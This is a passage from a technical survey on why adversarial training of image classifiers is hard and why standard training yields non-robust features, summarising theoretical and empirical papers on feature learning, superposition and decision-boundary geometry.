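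The result on random labels also does not carry over directly to ordinary training. With true labels and no regularisation, PGD training on its own fitted nearly all the attacked images at 8/255, so moving targets cannot prevent a large network from reaching a low loss at that perturbation budget, though they could still slow its training. At 64/255, PGD training failed even with true labels, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy. The researchers attributed the PGD failure to unstable gradients, but according to Yang and colleagues' measurements, the perturbation regions of some CIFAR-10 classes overlap at that budget, so a perfect fit was impossible anyway.

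### Attack and training as a game

When an attacker and a network take turns responding to each other, they play a zero-sum game. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such a game may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

The setting has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and features that are independent given the label. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. The attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, so it can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w\cdot x)$, plus a penalty on large weights. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and then the classifier trains to completion on the attacked data.

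In the eleven-coordinate example, a weak coordinate has an average of 0.1 in the label's direction, and the attacker has a budget of 0.2. If the coordinate's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the average to −0.1. The coordinate now points to the wrong class, so retraining makes its weight negative. The attacker then pushes the other way, raising the average to 0.3. This makes the coordinate more informative than it was on clean data, so retraining makes its weight positive again, and the cycle repeats. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next if the coordinate's average is smaller than the budget.

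The weights could still converge if they shrank to zero as they flipped. The proof rules this out using data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The weak features have averages below half the budget and bounded variance. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier relies on the weak features in every round and never converges.

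The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to bring its average to zero, so that the feature carries no useful information. In the example above, this takes half the budget. An attacker who always uses the full budget shifts the average past zero, which gives the classifier a reason to flip the sign of the weight.

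For a linear classifier, there is a way to avoid the cycle, which is to put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Minimising this gives zero weight to the non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 synthetic training examples. Under alternating training, the weights kept fluctuating, and the classifier had perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. With the formula in the loss, the weights were much more stable.

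The theorem applies less to ordinary adversarial training than it may seem to, because it assumes the classifier trains to completion between attacks, while in practice the attack is usually recomputed after every gradient step. For this linear classifier, if no weight is exactly zero, a gradient step on freshly attacked examples is identical to a gradient step on the loss above. That loss is convex, so gradient descent converges if the learning rate shrinks suitably. The cycling therefore comes from letting the weights move too far between attacks. Whether a deep network's weights move too far in a single step is a separate question.

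### Exact training curves in high dimensions

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates how the adversarial loss changes over training when the attack is recomputed at every step. The analysis covers models that depend on the input only through one weighted sum, such as linear and logistic regression. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget, and training uses each example only once. As the number of input dimensions grows, random fluctuations between runs vanish, and the loss follows a curve given by a system of differential equations.

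The results are most explicit for linear regression with a single Gaussian distribution. Let $R$ be the clean loss, which is half the mean squared error. The attacker can move the prediction by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, always away from the target, so the adversarial loss is

$$L_\varepsilon = R + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|w\|\sqrt{2R} + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Sabelli shows that the average update is the same as in ordinary regression with a different learning rate and an added ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both depend on the ratio $q = \|w\|/\sqrt{2R}$, the length of the weight vector divided by the typical size of the error. For a nominal learning rate $\eta$,

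$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\Big(1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q}.$$

Suppose the budget is 0.5. When the weights are small compared with the error, for example at $q = 0.1$, the learning rate is almost unchanged but the penalty is 4.1. If the inputs have unit variance in every direction, a constant penalty of 4.1 would hold the weights to a fifth of their correct values. At $q = 10$, the penalty falls to 0.06 and the effective learning rate is five times the nominal one. The attack therefore holds the weights back when they are small and makes the steps larger when the error is small. This resembles the slow start and unsteady end that Liu and colleagues measured in deep networks, although the calculation does not cover those networks.

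In ordinary regression with noiseless targets, any constant learning rate below a certain threshold moves the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate does this when the examples are attacked. The largest rate that still brings the weights closer shrinks to zero as they approach the optimum, because individual attacked examples still produce sizeable gradients there. Training with a constant rate can still converge to a stable loss, but one above the minimum.

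The minimum depends on the budget. With unit variance in every direction, the best weights under attack are the same as the best clean weights for any budget up to about 0.80. Between 0.80 and 1.25 they shrink, and at a budget of 1 they are exactly half the clean weights. From 1.25 upwards they are all zero, so the model predicts zero for every input, much like the constant classifier at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ in the one-weight example. An input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a length of about 55 here, so a budget of little more than 2% of that length makes every nonzero set of weights worse than all-zero weights.

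## Why gradient descent learns features that an attacker can reverse

At the usual perturbation budgets, both robust and non-robust classifiers can fit the clean training images, but standard training nearly always produces a non-robust one. A common explanation is that gradient descent learns non-robust features first because they are frequent and predict the label well. The clean loss then falls close to zero, and its gradient shrinks too, before the network has learned many features that still predict the label under attack.

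### Two solutions with the same clean loss

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a version of this explanation for a small convolutional network. Their artificial images consist of patches. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every patch contains one of the two, plus random noise $\xi_p$:

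$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad \text{or} \quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p.$$

The robust feature is much stronger than the non-robust one ($\alpha_p$ is much larger than $\beta_p$), but it appears in far fewer patches. In a photograph of a cat, a robust patch might show an ear, while the many non-robust patches contain faint textures that look like noise to a person. The attacker's budget is about the size of $\beta_p$, which is enough to replace a patch's non-robust feature with another class's but too little to erase the robust feature.

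The network has several filters $w_{i,r}$ for each class $i$, and its score for that class is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \sigma(w_{i,r}\cdot x_p).$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU that grows cubically for small positive inputs and linearly for larger ones. If all the filters for each class point along its non-robust feature and are long enough, the clean loss is close to zero, but an attacker can change nearly every prediction. Filters along the robust features also bring the clean loss close to zero, and they make the network robust. Which solution the network learns therefore depends on the path that gradient descent takes.

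### Why the weaker feature grows faster

During training, each filter is roughly $A u_i + B v_i$, plus noise. Both coefficients start small, so the activations are in the cubic part of $\sigma$. Differentiating the loss shows that the coefficients grow at each step by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum_{\text{robust } p} \alpha_p^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum_{\text{non-robust } p} \beta_p^3.$$

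Li and Li's simulation uses one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows almost twice as fast when both start equal. As in the eleven-coordinate example, the many weak signals together outweigh the strong one.

The squares then widen the gap between the coefficients, because a coefficient grows faster the larger it already is. If $A$ and $B$ start equal and follow these rates exactly, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ starts growing rapidly. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the gradient of the loss falls almost to zero, and $A$ stops growing.

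Li and Li prove that standard training on such data gives near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy on new images. The attack in their proof replaces one class's non-robust feature with another's. It requires no knowledge of the network, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

### What adversarial training changes

Li and Li analyse adversarial training with an attack that takes one step along the input gradient and stays within the budget. The weights are small at first, so the input gradient is tiny and the attack barely changes the images. The network therefore learns non-robust features, much as it would from clean images. Once those features are strong enough, the attack erases them from the training images and $B$ stops growing. The attack can remove only part of the robust feature, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually overtakes $B$.

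In the simulation, this switch happened at about epoch 150 of 1,000. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy on test data and no robust accuracy. Afterwards, robust accuracy began to rise.

The growth rates also suggest why robust learning is slow. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the attack cuts the robust patch's strength from 2 to 0.8, so its sum falls from $2^3 = 8$ to $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. For coefficients of equal size, the robust feature under attack grows about 1/29 as fast as the non-robust feature does on clean images.

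The early stage may result partly from the chosen attack. FGSM changes the input by the full budget however small the gradient is, so in this simulation it would erase the non-robust feature from the start. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks, such as PGD, and deeper networks to future work.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that the non-robust sum is much larger than the robust one. If one of the fifteen non-robust patches in the simulation became a second robust patch, the robust sum would be larger, at 16 compared with 14. The proof assumes that images have this structure and doesn't test whether they do.

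To test the theory on real images, Li and Li made two altered versions each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a method similar to the one Ilyas and colleagues used to remove non-robust features. One version preserved what a standard network represents, and the other preserved what an adversarially trained network represents. During standard training, new networks mostly learned to classify the first version. Adversarial training limited this learning and improved accuracy on the second version. The results agree with the theory, but the test is partly circular, because images that preserve what one standard network responds to should be easy for another to classify.

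### Do non-robust features come first?

Other evidence suggests instead that networks learn robust features first. Tsilivis and Kempe define features as the eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel matrix $K(X,X)$. In a very wide network trained with squared loss, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks over time $t$ as $e^{-\lambda\mu t}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The network therefore learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first, and in their experiments these were mostly robust. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves this pattern.

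In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) also report that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. They found that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features. This fits Humayun and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation delayed or removed the late rise in robustness.

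Something similar happens with natural corruptions such as noise and blur. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's shallow layers represented clean and corrupted images most similarly early in standard training. Freezing these layers early on raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. However, natural corruptions aren't chosen to raise the network's loss, so this may not carry over to adversarial attacks.

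It is therefore doubtful that networks generally learn non-robust features first. Both sets of results fit a weaker claim, that networks end up relying heavily on non-robust features after standard training, whichever kind they learn first. If they learn robust features first and some clean loss remains, gradient descent can reduce it by adding non-robust features.

### Good features with small impurities

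Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that standard training does learn robust features, but contaminates each of them slightly. (Yuanzhi Li is an author of both this paper and the later proof.) In their model, each input combines a few patterns from a large set:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi.$$

The $d$ patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and only about $s$ of the coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero in each input. The label $y$ is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, where the fixed weights $w^\star_j$ have similar sizes.

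Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after standard training of a two-layer ReLU network, many neurons have weights that look, up to scale, like

$$w \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{s}{d}\right)\sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta(s/d)$ stands for a number of the order of $s/d$. The first term is a pure feature that detects one pattern. The sum, which they call a dense mixture, adds a trace of every other pattern.

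A clean input contains few patterns, so it barely overlaps with the mixture. A perturbation of the same length that adds a little of every pattern overlaps with the mixture about $\sqrt{d}$ times as strongly, where $d$ is the number of patterns. With 10,000 patterns, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. The perturbation shifts each neuron only slightly, but the shifts add up over all the active neurons and can change the prediction.

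The mixture builds up because of how gradient descent works. On average, a step moves a neuron along the direction $\sum_j w^\star_j M_j$ by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,p_{\text{wrong}}(x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{neuron active on } x]\cdot \Big|\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big|\,\Big],$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. None of the three factors can be negative, so each step adds a little more of the mixture. This would happen even if the neurons started as pure features. More clean data would not help either, since the result holds with unlimited training examples and a penalty on large weights.

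Attacked images overlap with the mixture, so training on them removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training that starts from clean-trained weights makes the network robust while changing the weights by a tiny fraction of their size. They also prove that no classifier using the network's kernel, fixed at the start of training, can be meaningfully robust on such data, even when a linear classifier can separate the clean inputs. This is consistent with Loo and colleagues' finding that an untrained network's kernel supported almost no robustness.

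Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in a ResNet-34 with adversarially trained early layers. They retrained the later layers from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images, then trained those layers adversarially. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, yet most neurons' weights stayed close to their clean-trained values. However, they stopped this stage as soon as accuracy reached its earlier level, because longer training could change individual neurons too much. Stopping early may therefore partly explain why the weights changed so little.

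### Replacing features or cleaning them

Li and Li argue that standard training learns the wrong features, so adversarial training must build up robust features that standard training barely learned. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the network already has most of each robust feature. They state that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones, and that it mostly purifies a small part of each feature. Both proofs can be correct because they assume different data, but it is uncertain which kind of data real images resemble.

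Adversarial training works about equally well whether it starts from clean-trained or random weights. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from clean-trained weights and 45.7% from random weights. This result could be consistent with either account.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained only the batch normalisation layers of a clean-trained CIFAR-10 network, which gave moderate robustness. The same training on a network with random features gave no meaningful robustness. Clean-trained features therefore contain something that a robust classifier can use, which is evidence against the view that adversarial training replaces them completely. But the result doesn't establish purification either, because batch normalisation only rescales and shifts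 whole channels. It can scale down a non-robust feature but can't remove a mixture from inside a filter.

Tsilivis and Kempe found evidence that adversarial training adds new robust features to a network's kernel and gives robust features more weight. The robust kernel features of standard networks were not enough on their own for robust classification. Robust and non-robust features may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that the two types respond to entangled patterns.

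A clearer test would start three adversarial training runs from the same clean-trained network. The first would only rescale the existing filters, the second would make small changes within each filter, and the third would freeze the existing filters and train new ones alongside them. The results would favour purification if small changes within filters recovered nearly all the robust accuracy on training images and rescaling did not. They would favour Li and Li's account if only new filters recovered that accuracy. Training speed would also help distinguish the two, because removing a small impurity should lower the adversarial loss sooner than growing a feature from almost nothing. Walter and colleagues' experiment resembles only the first run.

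### Merged features and finer labels

Gradient descent can also produce a non-robust classifier by merging features that would be robust if kept separate. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) studies two classes, each made up of several clusters of points. The $k$ cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The paper proves that in a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent gives every neuron for a class roughly the average of that class's cluster centres.

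If we ignore the noise, a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ can bring an input to this averaged classifier's decision boundary. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, that length is about 17.5. The centres are about 78 apart, so a classifier that recognised each cluster separately could in principle resist perturbations of length up to about 39. The gap between the two classifiers widens as the number of clusters grows.

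They changed the labels to test this explanation. They prove that when training uses a separate label for each cluster, gradient descent learns the individual centres and gives the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. They also trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the ten original labels or two broad ones, and tested both on the two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust to PGD attacks, although neither kind had trained on adversarial examples.

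Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a non-robust network that also has almost no loss on the finer labels, so robustness still depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

### More features than dimensions

All three proofs make the features perpendicular. Real networks may not have room for this. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's activations as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. If the directions have length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

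$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small on natural inputs, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many at the same time. Suppose feature $j$ overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. A natural input that activates one of them at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the reading of feature $j$. An attacker who can change the features by a total Euclidean length of 1 can raise all 100 by 0.1 each, which adds 1 to the reading.

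Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When features are rarely active, the network can store more of them with little added error on normal inputs, so making features rarer increases superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier in which each input value is evidence for one class. They forced the evidence through a narrow bottleneck layer and could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between class directions. The attacks PGD found closely matched it, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The researchers also put bottlenecks in vision transformers trained on photographs.

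| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy reconstruction, Gorton and Lewis | Features became rarer, which increased superposition | Attacks did more damage |
| Toy reconstruction, Gorton and Lewis | Half the training loss came from attacked inputs | The network stored fewer features per dimension |
| Toy classifier, Stevinson and colleagues | The bottleneck became as wide as the number of classes | No attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts |
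| Vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues | The bottleneck narrowed from ten dimensions to two | The correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.16 to 0.89 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis | The network had adversarial training | Its activations were easier to reconstruct from a few features |

The toy experiments give causal evidence, since changing the amount of superposition changed how vulnerable the networks were. The sparsity experiment is less direct, because making features rarer also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should make the networks look more robust, which would hide the effect they found. Factors other than the total amount of superposition also matter. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often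 more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

The image-classifier evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of the bottleneck, but the correlation they measured describes how attacks affect different classes, not how easily the attacks succeed. The narrowest bottleneck also reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Strong penalties on large weights had a similar effect without a bottleneck, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79 as the number of directions holding 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6.

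With ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with hundreds of dimensions are still easy to attack. Overlap between class directions in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although features in earlier layers could also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and they say other causes may matter more in some networks.

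Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition or measure it directly in ordinary image classifiers, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which would happen if those networks had less superposition. But adversarially trained networks may also discard information, which could make their activations easier to reconstruct regardless of superposition.

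They also found that PGD images activated an average of 351 features in the last stage of the ResNet18, compared with 128 for FGSM images and 126 for clean images. This is consistent with the idea that stronger attacks exploit interference, but the correlation does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may also explain why adversarial training is difficult. Superposition lets a network behave like a larger one, so if robustness requires less superposition, the network has less capacity to fit its training images. They did not test whether this reduced capacity makes adversarial loss fall more slowly.

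Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop non-robust features. Elimadi uses the same kind of toy network but sets in advance which features are robust, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The network trained normally kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

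This supports Li and Li's view that adversarial training suppresses whole features, but the experiment's design made that result likely. The attacker's budget is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. At the highest sparsity level the budget is therefore about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can overwrite any weak feature with a fraction of the budget, and the network gains very little from reconstructing it. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. No one has tested whether real image classifiers lose superposition for the same reason.

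### From overlapping features to interfering examples

Features interfere with each other within a single input, with the weights fixed, whereas training examples interfere with each other through weight updates.

The two could be linked through the neural tangent kernel. If a network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden activations $h(x)$, the last layer contributes $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ to the kernel between two inputs. Writing the activations in terms of features gives

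$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = \sum_{p,q} a_p(x)\,a_q(x')\,(v_p\cdot v_q).$$

If the features are perpendicular, a training step on one image changes the output for another only through features active in both. In superposition, unrelated features also contribute, so a training step on an image of a truck can change the output for a horse even if the two images have no active features in common.

An attack could make this worse by activating more features. If both images go from 126 active features to 351, the number of pairs in the sum rises almost eightfold. The extra terms can be positive or negative and may partly cancel, so the kernel between images of different classes won't necessarily grow. Researchers could test this by training networks with bottlenecks of different widths and comparing the weight gradients of attacked images from different classes. If superposition causes interference between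 training examples, those gradients should oppose each other more in the narrower networks, and the adversarial loss should fall more slowly.

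## Where training puts the decision boundary

An attack succeeds when the decision boundary passes through the region of allowed perturbations around an image. A network can bring the clean loss close to zero even when the boundary is very close to each training image, as long as its output changes steeply between the image and the boundary. Feature-based accounts explain which patterns move an image across the boundary, while geometric accounts are meant to explain why training leaves the boundary so close.

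### The dimpled manifold model

Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like noise. Natural images lie on or near a curved surface, the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A simple picture of this is a horizontal sheet of paper in the middle of a room, with red and blue points on it, one colour for each class. Upright walls through the paper would separate the colours and leave most points far from any wall. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that networks instead learn a boundary that lies almost flat against the paper, with shallow dimples that take it just below the red points and just above the blue ones.

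Training reaches this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position. Where it passes above the paper, the network gives every point the same colour, say blue, so gradient descent pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified red points. Where it passes below the paper, the blue points are misclassified and the boundary moves up. Within a few epochs, these corrections bring the boundary close to the data everywhere. Gradient descent then bends it, more slowly, to the correct side of each group of points. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the paper, but that steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny perpendicular push.

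The model accounts for several known facts about adversarial examples:

- Perturbations can be tiny because the boundary is close to every image.
- Perturbations look like noise because they point away from the manifold, not towards images of the target class.
- Robustness tends to cost accuracy because a network with a gentler slope needs deeper dimples and sharper turns.

Shamir and colleagues also offer another explanation for the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on attacked images with the attacker's labels. The attack moves each cat image just across the first network's boundary, and the image is relabeled "dog". The new network therefore learns to classify images on that side as dogs, as the first network did, and its boundary ends up in nearly the same place. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with non-robust features, which would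 correspond to directions off the manifold.

In this model, adversarial examples are harder to fit because they require a larger change to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is a small distance $a$ from an image, and the attack moves the image by $2a$, to the same distance on the wrong side. To fit the attacked image, the boundary must move about $2a$ further from the original. This takes many more corrections, and the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. Shamir and colleagues describe adversarial training as deepening the dimples and illustrate this with two small networks, but they don't measure how much longer deeper dimples take to form.

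### Tests of the model

Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in two dimensions and on points in a plane in three dimensions. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs and then developed dimples. An image classifier's boundary can't be drawn this way, so they tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet50. That distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further.

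They also measured the direction of attacks. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and found the part of each PGD perturbation that lay along the manifold. The table gives the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of this part, so a higher ratio means the attack is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. But a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to a manifold with few dimensions, with a ratio of about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for $n$ image dimensions and $k$ manifold dimensions.

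| Dataset | Image dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for attacks | Share of the attack's effect from the part along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

The attacks were nearly perpendicular on all three datasets, but they were more perpendicular than random vectors only on CIFAR-10. The small shares in the last column are also weak evidence. If a network is roughly linear around an image and its gradient points in a random direction, the expected share is $k/n$, which is 2% for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. Attacks restricted to the manifold had to go about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones, which is also in the range chance would produce.

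The autoencoders were rough approximations too. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a test image and its reconstruction, while an unrestricted attack needed to move the image only about 0.3. (The mean squared error they report implies a distance of about 0.55, still larger than the attack's.) The manifold may therefore have a different direction at the reconstruction than at the image.

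Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that earlier work found adversarial examples on the data manifold as well, so a network's behaviour off the manifold cannot fully explain them.

### Directions that carry no information

Earlier work also poses a difficulty for the dimpled model. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) removed the fine detail from CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only a 16-by-16 block of low frequencies out of 32 by 32. The filtered images do not vary in the removed directions, so those directions lie off the manifold. A network trained on these images became almost insensitive to high-frequency changes, whereas the boundary should have been close in those directions if networks generally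 exploited them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help to tell the classes apart.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In a fully connected network, each gradient step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The filtered images are zero in the removed directions, so training on them would not change the weights in those directions. In Shamir and colleagues' three-dimensional experiment, the coordinate perpendicular to the plane is 0.5 for every point, so gradient descent can change the weights on that coordinate. The filtered images also probably lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the frequencies that remain, so dimples could still form within those frequencies.

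Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away in directions besides that of the attack. The perturbations used in training were mostly low-frequency, yet the distance to the boundary grew most in high-frequency directions. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network no longer used some high-frequency features that networks rely on after standard training.

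The boundary can also change locally. In one experiment, 100 of a trained ResNet-18's training images were replaced with adversarial versions, and the network was trained a little further. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 other training images. A network can therefore fit a small saved set of adversarial images without becoming robust elsewhere.

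### Distance to the boundary during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues measured the distance from images to the decision boundary after every epoch. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation. DeepFool may miss a closer point on the network's actual boundary, so its distances are upper bounds.

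In one experiment, the distance from an image to the decision boundary of a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST was averaged over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was still falling late in the 40-epoch run, when accuracy had almost stopped changing. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

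They then repeated the run with half of each batch replaced by PGD examples. The distance again jumped after the first epoch, but this time it fell only slightly afterward. On MNIST, it rose slightly during adversarial training, and the average Euclidean distance was nearly twice as large as under standard training.

Mickisch and colleagues argue that neither overfitting nor a lack of capacity explains why the distance to the decision boundary falls under standard training. The distance fell while test error was still improving, which is hard to explain by overfitting. The same network designs kept the boundary further away when trained on adversarial examples, so they had enough capacity to do it.

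These curves only partly support the dimpled model. During standard training, the boundary first moved away from the images and then towards them, but the approach lasted longer than a brief clinging phase would suggest. Shamir and colleagues saw the distance level off instead, though they used a different dataset and network. The average distance also doesn't measure the boundary's shape, so a boundary without dimples could produce a similar curve.

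Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they got closer during both kinds of training. To fit a misclassified image, training must move the boundary past it, so the boundary has to get closer first. An image that the network has only just fitted is therefore still close to the boundary, where a small perturbation can make the network misclassify it again. Mickisch and colleagues note that this accounts for only part of the fall in distance.

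### Training that converges to a fragile boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Ohad Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that a decision boundary can remain fragile however long training continues. (Adi Shamir, who proposed the dimpled model, is a different researcher.) They study two-layer ReLU networks trained with a logistic or exponential loss on two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$.

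Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Earlier work had shown how the proportions of the weights behave in the limit of very small gradient steps. If the loss becomes low enough, they approach those of a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

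Training thus favours small weights that still give each example the required output. For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With a hidden layer, small weights can instead put the boundary close to the examples.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, where example $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the examples belong to each class. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, fit them equally well:

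$$f_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{d}\,x_j\cdot x - 1\right), \qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x_j\cdot x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, and both networks output exactly $y_i$ on $x_i$. In the robust network, the bias of $-1$ keeps each unit off until the input is fairly close to that unit's own example, so no perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ can change an answer. The fragile network has smaller weights and no biases, so training would favour it over the robust one. But each example leaves the units for all the other examples exactly at their threshold, so an attacker can slightly activate every unit of the opposite class. These small activations add up, and a perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ flips the answer. With 3,072 dimensions, the robust network withstands any perturbation up to length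 27.7, while the fragile one fails at 2.8.

The general theorem covers $m$ examples of length $\sqrt d$, with each class making up at least a fixed share of them. The examples must also be nearly perpendicular to each other, in the sense that

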